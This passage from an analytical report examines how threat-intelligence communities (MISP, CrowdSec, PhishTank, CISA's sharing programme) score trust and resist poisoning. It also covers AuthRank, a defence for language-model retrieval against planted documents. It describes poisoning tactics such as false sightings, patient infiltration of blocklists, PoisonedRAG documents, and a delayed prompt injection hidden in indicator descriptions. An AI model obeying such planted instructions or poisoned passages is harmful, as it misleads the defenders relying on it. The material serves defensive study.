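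Antivirus companies were also a fairly small group that could meet in Berlin and demand better information about where samples came from. Operators of a public wiki or package registry can't easily demand the same from anonymous contributors. The antivirus industry's experience applies most directly to threat feeds run by known organisations. Subscribers' tools block whatever these feeds list, so a false entry can cut off a harmless address, much as Microsoft's false detections disabled printer software.

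## How threat-intelligence communities calculate trust

A company that receives thousands of suspicious addresses from a threat feed can't investigate each one before deciding what to block. Communities that share threat intelligence therefore score indicators such as these addresses, and members' tools block the ones that score high enough. A score can depend on how old the indicator is, who reported it, and what other members have seen since.

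### How an indicator travels through MISP

MISP, the open-source platform with the signed events described earlier, has no central server. Communities run their own servers and connect them to others. A server can send events to its neighbours or fetch events from them, and an administrator can pick single events to pass on. The producer of an event can limit it to their own organisation, everyone on the same server, directly connected servers, or a named group, or can share it with all communities. An event shared with all communities can pass through any number of servers.

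Suppose a bank publishes the IP address of a phishing server. A national sharing group copies the record, a European group copies it from the national group, and a hospital's firewall then blocks the address. The hospital may know nothing about the bank or how it found the address. Even if the record has a valid signature, the hospital has to decide whether to believe it.

*Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a threat-sharing community that became too large to rely on personal trust. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, runs it for the private sector. Its users knew each other in 2012, but by January 2018 it had 1,646 users from 845 organisations, and they had shared more than a million pieces of data. Most member organisations only read the data. CIRCL's slides *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024) give a figure of 125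 contributing organisations for 2018, or at most about one in seven. Iklody and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could share fake information to harm an organisation or disrupt the community.

Members also want different things from the data. Those who block addresses automatically want few false positives, while those who study attackers want as many indicators as possible. The second group even wants to know about false positives, because it can learn something from them about how attackers and defenders react to each other. No single threshold suits both groups, so MISP lets each organisation set its own.

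### The Admiralty Code

Producers can tag an indicator to show how much they trust it. One set of tags comes from the Admiralty Code, which defence and security organisations have used since the 1940s. The code grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The table combines the definitions in Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, with the values CIRCL gives for scoring in MISP.

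| Source | Value | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 100 | 1: confirmed by other independent sources | 100 |
| B: usually reliable | 75 | 2: probably true; unconfirmed but consistent with other information | 75 |
| C: fairly reliable | 50 | 3: possibly true; agrees with some other information | 50 |
| D: not usually reliable | 25 | 4: doubtful; possible, but no other information exists | 25 |
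| E: unreliable | 0 | 5: improbable; other information contradicts it | 0 |
| F: cannot be judged | 50? | 6: cannot be judged | 50? |

CIRCL itself added the question marks. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) explains that a source with no history must get an F, which doesn't mean it is untrustworthy. But if F is worth 50 points, a new source outranks one with a poor record, so a contributor with a D or an E could raise its score by coming back under a new name. Giving new sources 0 points would remove that incentive, but honest newcomers would then score the same as known liars.

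The first report of a new attack causes a similar problem. Grade 4 fits because no other information exists, but grade 6 arguably fits too. The report's value is 25 under grade 4 and 50 under grade 6. Grade 1 requires independent confirmation, so a grader has to notice when several servers have relayed the same event.

### Do analysts apply the grades as intended?

Under military doctrine, analysts should grade the source and the information independently, but Icard reviews research that suggests they don't. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 ratings from two US intelligence units on field exercises. The two grades matched in 87% of them, as in A1, B2 or C3.

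That figure needs some care because 518 of the 695 ratings were B2. When nearly every letter is B and nearly every number is 2, most grades will match even if analysts judge them separately. Of the other 177 ratings, 90 (51%) still matched, although matching pairs make up only 5 of the 35 other possible combinations. The two grades were therefore linked, but the more serious problem may be that three-quarters of the reports got the same rating, which gives readers little help in telling them apart.

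Analysts were also inconsistent with one another. Their information grade differed from the instructor's about 49% of the time, compared with 15% for their source grade. This is a problem for a scoring system because readers seem to give more weight to the less consistent grade. In a 1975 study by Samet, 35 of 37 officers gave the information grade about three times the weight of the source grade when estimating how likely a report was to be true.

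How people weight the two grades seems to depend on the question they are asked. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information with different combinations of grades. The analysts considered E1 (the worst source with the best information) more likely to be accurate than A5 (the best source with the worst information), but they considered A5 more trustworthy. They were about equally likely to use either. Kelly and colleagues also recount that when Samet's officers judged the same grades in two different ways, their answers tied or conflicted in about a third of cases.

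Some link between the grades is reasonable, because reliable sources are more often right. But a formula that averages them will partly count the same impression twice. All these studies concern intelligence reports, and people who tag IP addresses may behave differently.

### A score that falls with age

An IP address that belonged to an attacker last month may belong to a harmless customer today. MISP can therefore give each indicator a base score that falls as time passes. Iklody and colleagues proposed the formula, and Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, tried it on real data. The base score is

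base_score = w_tags × tags + w_source × source_confidence

Here source_confidence is the receiver's trust in the organisation that published the indicator, from 0 to 1. The two weights, w_tags and w_source, add up to 100. The term "tags" is also a number from 0 to 1, which comes from the tags on the indicator:

tags = Σ (value_i × weight_i) / Σ (100 × weight_i)

The value of tag i is a number like those in the table above. Its weight reflects how much the community uses that kind of tag. The score at time t is then

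score = base_score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

where t is the time since somebody last saw the indicator, τ is its lifetime, after which the score is zero, and δ is the decay speed. With a δ below 1, the score falls slowly at first and then faster.

Suppose the bank tags its phishing address B, worth 75, and 1, worth 100. The community gives the source grade a weight of 80 and the information grade a weight of 20:

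tags = (75 × 80 + 100 × 20) / (100 × 80 + 100 × 20) = 0.80

MISP's built-in version leaves out source_confidence, according to CIRCL's slides, so the base score is 100 × 0.80 = 80. In this example, the lifetime is seven days, δ is 0.5 (which makes the exponent 2), and the hospital's firewall blocks addresses that score at least 30.

| Days after publication | Score with no sighting | Score with a sighting on day 4 |
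|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 73 | 73 |
| 4 | 54 | 80 |
| 5 | 39 | 78 |
| 6 | 21 (expired) | 73 |
| 7 | 0 | 65 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 |
| 10 | 0 | 21 (expired) |

Without a sighting, the address's score would drop below 30 after about 5.5 days. The sighting on day 4 resets the score to 80 and postpones expiry to about day 9.5. The record stays in MISP after it expires, so people who study attackers can still find it, but tools that request only current indicators no longer receive it.

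Expiry helps defend against poisoning because a planted indicator that nobody renews stops doing harm even if nobody notices it. Sentences in a wiki don't expire this way. A longer lifetime gives a planted indicator more time to do harm, but a shorter one drops indicators of real threats. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* says that attackers use most of their control servers for five days or less, and suggests watching for an IP address for a couple of weeks after its last sighting.

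Mokaddem and colleagues based their settings on a collection of about 584,000 phishing links. They ignored the long-lived links and set the lifetime to five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the removals were correct and 40% came too early, which is a serious drawback if those links were still dangerous.

The papers' settings are worth checking before anyone copies them. For phishing links, Mokaddem and colleagues wanted the score to halve after three of the five days. That requires a δ of about 0.74, but the paper gives 1.3, which is close to the reciprocal of 0.74. With a δ of 1.3, a score of 100 would fall to about 32 after three days. The same mistake seems to affect an example in both papers, where a δ of 0.55 supposedly halves the score in two days. It is unclear which value the simulation used.

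### What the missing term was for

The papers included source_confidence partly for cases where an attacker takes over a member organisation. Suppose the hospital learns that somebody has broken into the bank. With equal weights for tags and source, it could set the bank's source_confidence to 0, and the base score would be

50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0 = 40

Under the full formula, the address would then expire after three and a half days instead of five and a half. The hospital would still block the address at first, unless it raised its threshold above 40.

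The built-in formula has no separate term for who produced an indicator, and producers attach the tags that determine its base score. A malicious member can therefore grade its own false indicator A1 and get a base score of 100. Receivers can restrict which tags they use or write their own formula. Iklody and colleagues left to future research the question of how to learn a source's reliability from its past reports.

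### Sightings and false-positive reports

MISP (2017) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, all of which it calls sightings. A member can report that it has seen an indicator, that the indicator is a false positive, or that it will expire on a certain date. MISP records which organisation sent the report and, if the member specifies it, which kind of equipment produced it. Intrusion detection systems can send these reports automatically.

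A false sighting can keep a harmless address blocked. Suppose the hosting company shuts down the phishing server on day 3 and gives its address to a small online shop. A rival of the shop who has access to the community could send a sighting every five days, or 73 short reports a year. The score would never fall below 39, and the hospital would keep blocking the shop. CIRCL has suggested that a sighting should add a fixed amount to the score instead of resetting it, so that a burst of sightings would count for more than an occasional one. The rival would then have to send more reports, which other members might notice.

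The same thing could happen without a rival. A detection system that has downloaded the shop's address will match every visit to the shop. If it reports each match as a sighting, visits by ordinary customers will keep the indicator from expiring. The confirmation is circular, since the system looks for the address only because the community shared it.

Honest feedback may be too scarce to correct this. In January 2018, Iklody and colleagues counted 10,219 sightings in CIRCL's community, including 30 confirmed false positives, for more than a million pieces of data. At most about 1% of the data can have received any feedback, so for many indicators a single false report would be the only feedback.

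An attacker who wants the phishing server unblocked would send a false-positive report instead. The built-in score ignores these reports, so on day 4 it is 54 with or without one. MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) described plans to include them, and in October 2024 CIRCL's slides still listed the change as a future improvement. Ignoring the reports stops attackers from clearing their own addresses, but it also stops the shop's honest complaint from affecting the score.

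Some organisations add tools that do act on such reports. NVISO's *Report sightings from Kibana to MISP* (2020) shows how analysts can send feedback with one click, and suggests that other tools could remove indicators with too many false-positive reports. A script called *toids-remove.py* can stop an indicator from being used for detection when false positives make up a large enough percentage of its reports. With a 50% limit and one genuine sighting of the phishing server, two false reports would be enough to unblock it.

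A report can also apply more widely than its sender intends. If a member reports an address by its value, the report applies to every event on the server that contains that address, and servers can pass sightings on to one another. NVISO warns that its reporting script doesn't require a login by default, so anybody who can access the script could send a report in an organisation's name.

A tool could give more weight to reports from members with a good record, but it would need an estimate of their trustworthiness, which the built-in score lacks. Publishing removals is a simpler precaution. The *False Positives* page on abuse.ch lists entries recently removed from its community threat platforms after false-positive reports, and users with an account can look for removals that seem wrong.

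### Lists of known harmless items

Some items are so widely used that a report calling them malicious is probably a mistake or an attack. MISP has warning lists of such items, including the IP addresses of Akamai, which delivers web content for many sites. When an indicator matches a list, MISP can display a warning or leave the indicator out of what it sends to other tools. Each organisation can switch the lists on or off.

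The workflow in a curation guide from MISP goes further and automatically turns off detection for an IP address that matches a warning list. It sends matching web links and domains to a person for review, because a link to malware stored on Dropbox is a real threat even though Dropbox's domain is on a warning list. The workflow also checks file hashes against a database of known software, much as antivirus companies compare their detections with collections of clean files.

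Warning lists make it hard to convince a community that a major service is malicious, but they don't help a small online shop whose address isn't listed. They can also protect an attacker who operates from a listed address, so automatic filtering is riskier than a warning.

### CrowdSec's pooled blocklist

CrowdSec, a security company, makes decisions about trust centrally, whereas MISP leaves most of them to each member. CrowdSec's members install a free program, the Security Engine, which looks for signs of attack in a server's logs. When one of its detection rules matches, for instance after many failed logins from one IP address, the engine can block that address locally and report it to the company. In November 2026 CrowdSec counted more than 300,000 active engines, which sent over 60 million reports a day.

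A reported address has to pass several tests before it reaches the shared blocklist:

1. CrowdSec weights each report by its confidence in the detection rule. It counts 0, 25, 50 or 100% of a rule's reports, so 80 reports under a 25% rule count as 20. According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist* documentation, the rule must also be an official one that the member hasn't changed.
2. Only engines with at least six months of accurate, active reporting count.
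3. Depending on the rule, at least 50 engines or many more must report the address, and they must be spread across many different networks.
4. CrowdSec compares members' reports with what it sees on its own decoy servers, which exist only to attract attacks. A member gains trust when a decoy later records the same attack from the same address.
5. CrowdSec removes safe addresses, such as those of content delivery networks and of servers that look up domain names.

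Each test makes some attacks more expensive and leaves others open.

| Test | Attack it makes dearer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted official rules | Reporting harmless visitors under a homemade rule | False log entries fed to an official rule |
| Six months of accurate reports | Creating many new identities for one attack | Patient infiltration and hijacked members |
| Agreement across networks | Lying from one machine or one data centre | Lying from hijacked machines in many networks |
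| Comparison with decoys | Building a record out of invented attacks | Building a record out of real, common ones |
| Safe addresses | Getting a major service blocked | Getting a small business blocked |

CrowdSec checks the first condition by comparing the official rule's fingerprint with the one the engine reports. This identifies honest members who have edited a rule, but a dishonest member could make their engine report the official fingerprint. The fingerprint also can't show whether the events in the log happened.

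Attackers can also cause honest members to send false reports. Senders can forge their address in some kinds of network traffic, so an attacker could send many servers traffic that appears to come from the shop, and the servers' owners would report the shop in good faith. Even matching reports from 50 members would then be no evidence against the shop, because they would all result from the same forgery. CrowdSec considers how easily an attacker could trigger each rule with a forged address, but doesn't explain how this affects the final decision.

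### Patient infiltration

A trust score based on past behaviour is open to patient infiltration, in which an attacker behaves well until it has earned enough trust to make a lie count. Against CrowdSec's minimum of 50 engines, the rival who wanted the shop blocked would need

50 engines × 6 months = 300 engine-months

Assuming a small rented server costs $5 a month, that would come to $1,500. Spreading the servers over many networks would raise the total, as would a rule that requires more than 50 engines. The cost would probably deter a prankster, but not a criminal who expects to extort more than that from the shop.

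Earning the trust would be easy, because automated scanners constantly probe servers on the internet and the rival's engines could report them truthfully. The same scanners also probe CrowdSec's decoys, which would confirm the reports. After six months, all 50 engines could report the shop on the same day.

CrowdSec's *FAQ* says that wrong information leads to a severe and immediate loss of trust. But CrowdSec can reduce trust only after it recognises the lie, and by then members may have downloaded the list. The loss of trust does make the attack slow to repeat, because the rival would have to spend another six months building up new engines. The rival's best plan is therefore to save the lie for the day when it would do the most damage, such as the shop's biggest sale of the year.

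An attacker can avoid the wait by breaking into servers that already run established engines and inheriting their records, just as the attackers who stole LiteLLM's publishing key inherited its users' trust. CrowdSec lowers its trust in an engine if other members report that engine's own address. This should catch hijacked machines that also take part in ordinary attacks, but not ones that the attacker keeps out of such attacks.

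Honest reports can also lead to harmful listings. CrowdSec's FAQ describes a company whose 35,000 employees reach the web through four addresses. If one employee attacks enough servers, honest reports could get an address shared by thousands of colleagues blocked. CrowdSec advises members to use the mildest response that protects them, such as a CAPTCHA, and removes an address after 72 hours without new reports. Owners can also ask for removal. The first request takes up to 24 hours, and later ones take longer because attackers can use the same form.

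### Newcomers who are right

The tests that keep out liars also keep out honest members whom CrowdSec doesn't know yet. A hospital that installs the engine today and detects a new attack tomorrow can protect itself, but its report won't count towards the shared list for six months. According to the FAQ, which seems to describe an earlier version, members of every rank take part in the decision, but only the highest rank can publish without confirmation from a decoy. In that version, a newcomer's report could count sooner, but only if the attacker also visited a decoy.

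Reports of targeted attacks are the least likely to pass. CrowdSec says that most attackers in its data hit one or two machines and then vanish, so listing them would do little for other members. Leaving them out is sensible for a list with limited room, but an attacker who targeted 20 hospitals would also stay below the minimum of 50 engines, even if all 20 reported the attack correctly. Decoys wouldn't help much, since CrowdSec says they see only blind, internet-wide scanning.

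Members also have a reason to send reports of little value. Free users who contribute regularly get a list of 15,000 addresses, while those who don't, or whom CrowdSec has flagged for cheating, get at most 3,000. The reward encourages honest members to share but could tempt others to invent routine attacks. An honest member whose server is rarely attacked can get the smaller list simply because they have little to report.

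CrowdSec says these tests give its curated blocklists "zero false positives". Its pages are good evidence of how the system works, but they include no error count to support that claim. In its FAQ, CrowdSec accepts that the system might wrongly judge an address to be dangerous. It also says there that it plans to publish the program that makes these decisions but hasn't yet, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how the tests work together.

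CrowdSec's staff check some of the system's decisions by hand, meeting regularly to review addresses it has accepted or rejected. They also test new rules on live data before letting them affect the blocklist. After a suspected poisoning, they can rerun past reports under different rules. They could leave out the suspect engines to see which addresses had reached the blocklist only because of those engines.

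## Measurements of how shared feeds and trust scores perform

CrowdSec's claim of "zero false positives" is about ordinary error, meaning how often a feed is wrong when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Researchers also measure coverage, the share of real threats that a feed lists. A feed can do well on both measures and still be easy to poison, because an attacker needs only one false entry at the right moment. Resistance to poisoning therefore has to be measured separately, and researchers have done this far less often.

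### How much the feeds miss

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. For machines that scan the internet for weak targets, they had an unusually complete record to compare the feeds with. It came from a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them is almost certainly scanning. The telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners in three months. The nine scanning feeds listed 425,286 addresses between them in that time, and 363,799 of those were also in the telescope's records:

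scanners that the feeds listed: 363,799 / 20,674,149 = 1.76%

listed addresses that the telescope also saw: 363,799 / 425,286 = 85.5%

The feeds' entries were mostly accurate, but the feeds missed nearly all the scanners. The 14.5% of entries that the telescope didn't observe aren't necessarily mistakes, because a scanner that picks its targets may never contact the telescope's addresses. Coverage was better, at around 10%, for scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of those addresses in a day.

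The feeds also had little in common. Of the scanning addresses, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of the addresses that guess passwords. For spam, botnets, malware servers and attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, the figure was over 97%. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) found that paid feeds also shared few indicators, and that the shared ones took a month on average to reach the other vendor's feed. In 14 interviews, customers seemed less bothered by poor coverage than the researchers had expected. They mainly wanted to save their analysts' time.

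Because feeds overlap so little, most indicators come from a single source, the same information monopoly that made agents so easy to mislead in the laboratory. A subscriber who accepted only indicators that a second feed confirmed would lose nearly all the genuine ones in most categories. Even agreement between two feeds isn't necessarily confirmation. In one case, 93% of a small feed's addresses also appeared in a larger feed, which had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the small feed had copied those addresses or found them itself.

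PhishTank, a free service launched to track phishing sites, relies on volunteers, who submit suspicious web addresses and vote on one another's submissions. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, compared four weeks of its reports from the summer of 2007 with those of a company whose employees did the checking. Leaving aside one prolific gang, PhishTank had 8,296 phishing sites and the company had 8,730, with 5,711 in both. If the two had found their sites independently, the overlap would give an estimate of the total:

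8,296 × 8,730 / 5,711 ≈ 12,700

By that estimate, each had found about two-thirds of the sites. The real share was probably lower, because both seem to have received reports from the same organisation, which inflated the overlap.

The bigger difference was in speed. PhishTank received reports about 11 minutes earlier on average, but its volunteers took about 16 hours longer to reach a decision than the company, which verified its own reports within seconds. Most of a phishing site's victims may have visited it before the volunteers decided.

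Volunteers can have better coverage than automated services. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that Web of Trust, where users rate websites, identified more bad domains than three automated services did.

### Ordinary errors

Nobody has a complete list of harmless addresses, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were obviously wrong or would obviously cause trouble. They checked for addresses that no internet traffic could reach, addresses of popular websites, and addresses of content delivery networks, which each serve many sites. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and 21 contained an address belonging to a popular website, such as GitHub, Dropbox or Bing.

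One paid feed of malware addresses added 217,073 entries during the study. Up to 3,780, or 1.7%, belonged to popular websites or content delivery networks. Even a small share of such errors can do harm, because blocking one shared address can cut off many harmless sites. MISP's warning lists should catch most of these entries. This check misses small businesses listed by mistake or out of malice, so the true error rate may be much higher.

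PhishTank's volunteers also made few visible errors. Moore and Clayton found 42 reversals among about 176,000 decisions. They had to recheck entries periodically to find them, because PhishTank replaced reversed decisions without keeping a public record of the old ones. In 39 of the reversals, voters had wrongly labeled legitimate sites as phishing, including the main websites of eBay and two American banks. The first vote had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases.

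The error rate of 42 in 176,000, or about 0.02%, overstates how well the voters judged, because about 97% of the submissions were phishing sites and a voter could hardly go wrong on most of them. False accusations are better measured against the roughly 5,300 submissions that were not phishing, which gives a rate of about 0.7%. Both rates count only the mistakes that somebody disputed.

Voters rejected 44% of the reports from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% for the most active submitters. Moore and Clayton also looked at 161 users whose votes mostly fell on disputed reports. These users voted on the same reports nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. Some of this overlap is expected, because the users were selected for voting on disputed reports, which were rare. Moore and Clayton favor the explanation that well-meaning people tend to make the same mistakes. If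 so, ten inexperienced voters provide much less protection than ten independent checks would.

### A few contributors supply most of the data

A shared feed with many members can still depend heavily on a few of them. At PhishTank, 3,798 people and organisations took part over about eight months, but two organisations supplied 62% of the submissions, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes.

The votes per user followed a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values dominate. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who had cast more than x votes was roughly

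(x / 30)^(−0.646)

This gives 23% for 300 votes, 5% for 3,000 and about 1% for 30,000, so very few users are close to the average of 232 votes. Moore and Clayton point out that the usual argument for crowds, that many honest members outvote a few bad ones, fails when one busy account can do as much as thousands of others. They thought attackers were probably too disorganised to bribe a moderator. Hijacking a moderator's account might be easier, and attackers have since hijacked accounts on package registries.

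*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that contributions were even more unevenly spread in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that formed in March 2020 and grew to more than 4,000 members. Of these, 738 joined the group for submitting indicators and 47 submitted any. Ten people made 90% of the contributions.

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme shows how this concentration affects a feed over time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run the programme for government bodies and companies since 2016. The figures below come from an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

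| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of indicators collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped sharing. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* attributes the decision to security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that passes on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the collection that all participants can read and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Many customers may have observed the attacks, but anyone who broke into the platform could have tampered with most of both collections at once.

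Subscribers can't easily protect themselves by giving that company's entries less weight, because CISA removes the names of sources before sharing indicators. CISA adds its own opinion score, which subscribers can use to filter out likely false positives. The audit describes the score's purpose but doesn't measure its accuracy. The auditors examined 34 unclassified indicators from 2023 and 2024 to see whether CISA had classified them correctly and shared them promptly, not whether they were true.

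An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), was more critical of the quality of the shared information. Users told the auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on. CISA also couldn't substantiate its claim that the number of indicators rose by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, so the first row of the table deserves some caution.

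### What strict vetting filters out

The COVID-19 coalition applied a demanding test to submitted domains, adding them to its blocklist if ten or more security products on VirusTotal flagged them. It dropped domains with fewer than four flags and left the rest to a small pool of volunteers, who probably couldn't keep up.

Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted reached the blocklist. Almost everything on the list came from security companies, and 1.23% came from members. An attacker would presumably have found it difficult to get a harmless site past this test, but perhaps less difficult than one would expect from the number ten, because many antivirus products share an engine.

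The test also tended to exclude the COVID-19 threats the coalition had set out to find. Ten products had to have already detected a domain before it could be listed, so the list shifted towards ordinary phishing, and only 1.4 to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19. Yet the COVID-19 entries added the most new information. Bouwman and colleagues found that existing defences had already caught 25.1% of them when they were listed, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. The organisers later lowered the threshold for companies they trusted, which let in more new threats but also made it easier for a false report from one of those companies to be listed.

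To estimate ordinary error, Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours of listing. They found 26 abusive sites and three legitimate ones, which they counted as a 1% error rate. But most of the domains were offline, and others were parked or redirected visitors. The three legitimate sites were about 10% of the 29 whose content they could judge, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 27%. The 10% is probably too high, because many of the offline sites may have disappeared because they were malicious. A rival COVID-19 list from DomainTools included more genuine pandemic scams, at 6% of the domains visited, but 13% were legitimate. Many of the legitimate sites, such as one selling welding equipment in Wuhan, simply had a pandemic keyword in their name.

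### How somebody could rig the votes

Moore and Clayton used PhishTank's records to work out how well various precautions would stop an attacker, without attacking the service themselves. One kind of attacker would vote to clear their own phishing sites. Another would try to discredit the service by getting legitimate sites listed.

Counting only voters with a good record, which PhishTank's developers said they already did in some form, is a weak safeguard because a program that voted "phishing" every time would be right about 97% of the time without looking at any sites. It could do better still by voting only on the prolific gang's sites, whose web addresses followed a recognisable pattern. These sites made up 60% of all submissions, although they came from only 3,260 domains. CrowdSec has a similar weakness because participants can easily build trust by correctly reporting common scanners.

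Accuracy on typical submissions is a poor measure here because it barely separates an expert from the program. Suppose an expert is right about 99% of sites of either kind. Over 100 typical submissions, the expert gets about 99 right and the program gets 97. Over 100 legitimate sites, the expert still gets about 99 right, but the program gets none. A trust score should therefore give most of its credit for decisions that are hard to guess. A patient attacker could still earn that credit, but only by doing the work of judging hard cases correctly.

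The other precautions have their own problems. A limit on votes per person would stop the moderators, who do most of the work, while an attacker could get around it by using many false identities (a Sybil attack). Excluding anyone with more than a fixed number of mistakes would remove the most active submitter, who also had the most rejected reports (578). Excluding everyone with more than 5% of their reports rejected would remove 44% of submitters and lose 8,433 valid reports. Moore and Clayton suggest that PhishTank count only the moderators' votes when it suspects an attack, which would protect the list but make it less open.

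PhishTank guarded against circular confirmation by hiding the running tally until a user had voted, so early votes could not sway later ones. Shared agent memories could do the same by having each agent check a claim before it sees how many others agree.

### Fabricated threat reports

Much threat intelligence consists of written reports rather than lists of addresses. Security teams increasingly use language models to read these reports, and models can also write convincing fakes. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, first posted October 2025, revised 2026) summarises two experiments from 2025. Huang and colleagues concluded that people could not distinguish machine-written threat intelligence from the real thing, whatever their background. Shafee and colleagues showed that fake security text could mislead the programs that sort such reports and disrupt the systems that depend on them.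 Huang's result is plausible, because style is easy to imitate and a reader usually can't check an attack on somebody else's network.

A fake report can do harm even if nobody believes it. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, warn that attackers could add so many false entries that genuine intelligence becomes hard to find. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, describe a delayed prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in an indicator's description. The instructions stay in a threat database until an alert causes a security system to look up the indicator and pass its description to the system's language model. The paper's defence mainly checks for instructions and suspicious formatting, not false claims.

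*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes an early program trained to rate the credibility of security posts on Reddit. Graduate students labelled 2,000 posts, and the researchers kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough. The program performed modestly on a balanced set, matching the labels 71.5% of the time and accepting 26% of the posts that the students considered not credible. Dropping the posts that divided the students probably made the task easier.

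The program gave weight to the author's karma, the points that Reddit users earn from others' votes, and to links to well-known news sites. An attacker can add such a link in seconds and earn karma with harmless posts. The paper's title refers to preventing poisoning attacks, but the accuracy figure measures how often the program agreed with the students, so it reflects ordinary error and not resistance to attack.

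### AuthRank

AuthRank scores a document by how much other documents support it rather than by its wording. It adapts PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom cite each other, and a report may cite another only to refute it, so Jia and colleagues used a language model to infer the links.

The model compares the claims and keywords of two documents and gives them a score from 0 to 1 for how far the later one continues the earlier one. That score becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. To save computing time, the system compares only pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5. The authority of document i is then

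α(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ_j [w(j,i) / Σ_k w(j,k)] × α(j)

n is the number of documents, β is 0.85 and w(j,i) is the weight of the link from j to i. The first sum covers every document j that links to i, and the second covers all the links out of j. Each document starts with a small equal share of authority and passes 85% of its authority along its links, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the collection holds a genuine report A, two later reports that continue it, and a planted page P that nothing continues. The later reports and P each get 0.15/4 = 0.0375. Report A gets

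0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375) = 0.101

or 2.7 times as much as P.

This method favours old documents, which have had more time to collect links. AuthRank therefore reduces a document's authority by 1% of its original value for each month past a chosen age. A report two years past that age keeps 76%. To help new reports by established authors, AuthRank also averages the age-adjusted authority of each author's earlier documents. It then averages those figures across a document's authors and adds the result to the document's own authority. Finally, it rescales the scores so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1. A high score therefore means only that a document has more support than others in the same collection.

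To choose k passages for the model to read, the system retrieves the 2k most similar to the question, then sorts them by AuthRank and keeps the top k. Jia and colleagues rejected a single weighted sum of similarity and authority because it let well-supported but less relevant documents crowd out better matches. The system also gives the model each passage's score and instructs it to prefer high-scoring passages. An agent that searches repeatedly could use the scores at every step.

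The main test used questions from MS MARCO, a standard question-answering collection, with one to five poisoned documents per question generated by the PoisonedRAG method. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The collection has no dates or authors, so the test could not measure the effect of either adjustment.

They also built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and planted ten false passages for each of five queries.

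| Subject of the query | Correct answer | Planted answer | Highest genuine score | Highest planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What Fancy Bear is | State-sponsored group | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
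| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Security testing for companies | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | Criminal group | Desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, the search returned only planted passages, so sorting them could not help. With only low scores to go on, the model declined to answer, which was the best it could do with that evidence. The four correct answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups are famous enough that the model probably read about them in training, and Jia and colleagues don't report how it answered the same queries without the scores.

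Another test compared a model's answers with and without AuthRank. The researchers wrote a fictional blog post declaring a web domain harmless, as an attacker might do before using the domain for malware. The model called the domain benign without AuthRank, but answered that it didn't know when AuthRank was used. The post also claimed that no product on VirusTotal flagged the domain. That would probably be true of a domain not yet used in an attack, so an agent that checked the claim would have found support for the false conclusion that the domain was harmless.

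AuthRank would rate an honest researcher as just as suspicious if they were the first to report a new attack and had no earlier documents in the collection. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how often it happens. They also found that the model sometimes linked genuine documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained true facts.

None of these studies measures a live trust score against a determined poisoner. AuthRank's simulated attacker did not even know that the score existed. One who did could publish pages that support each other. If the attacker in the example above added two follow-ups to P, the collection would have six documents, and A and P would both score

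0.025 + 0.85 × (0.025 + 0.025) = 0.0675

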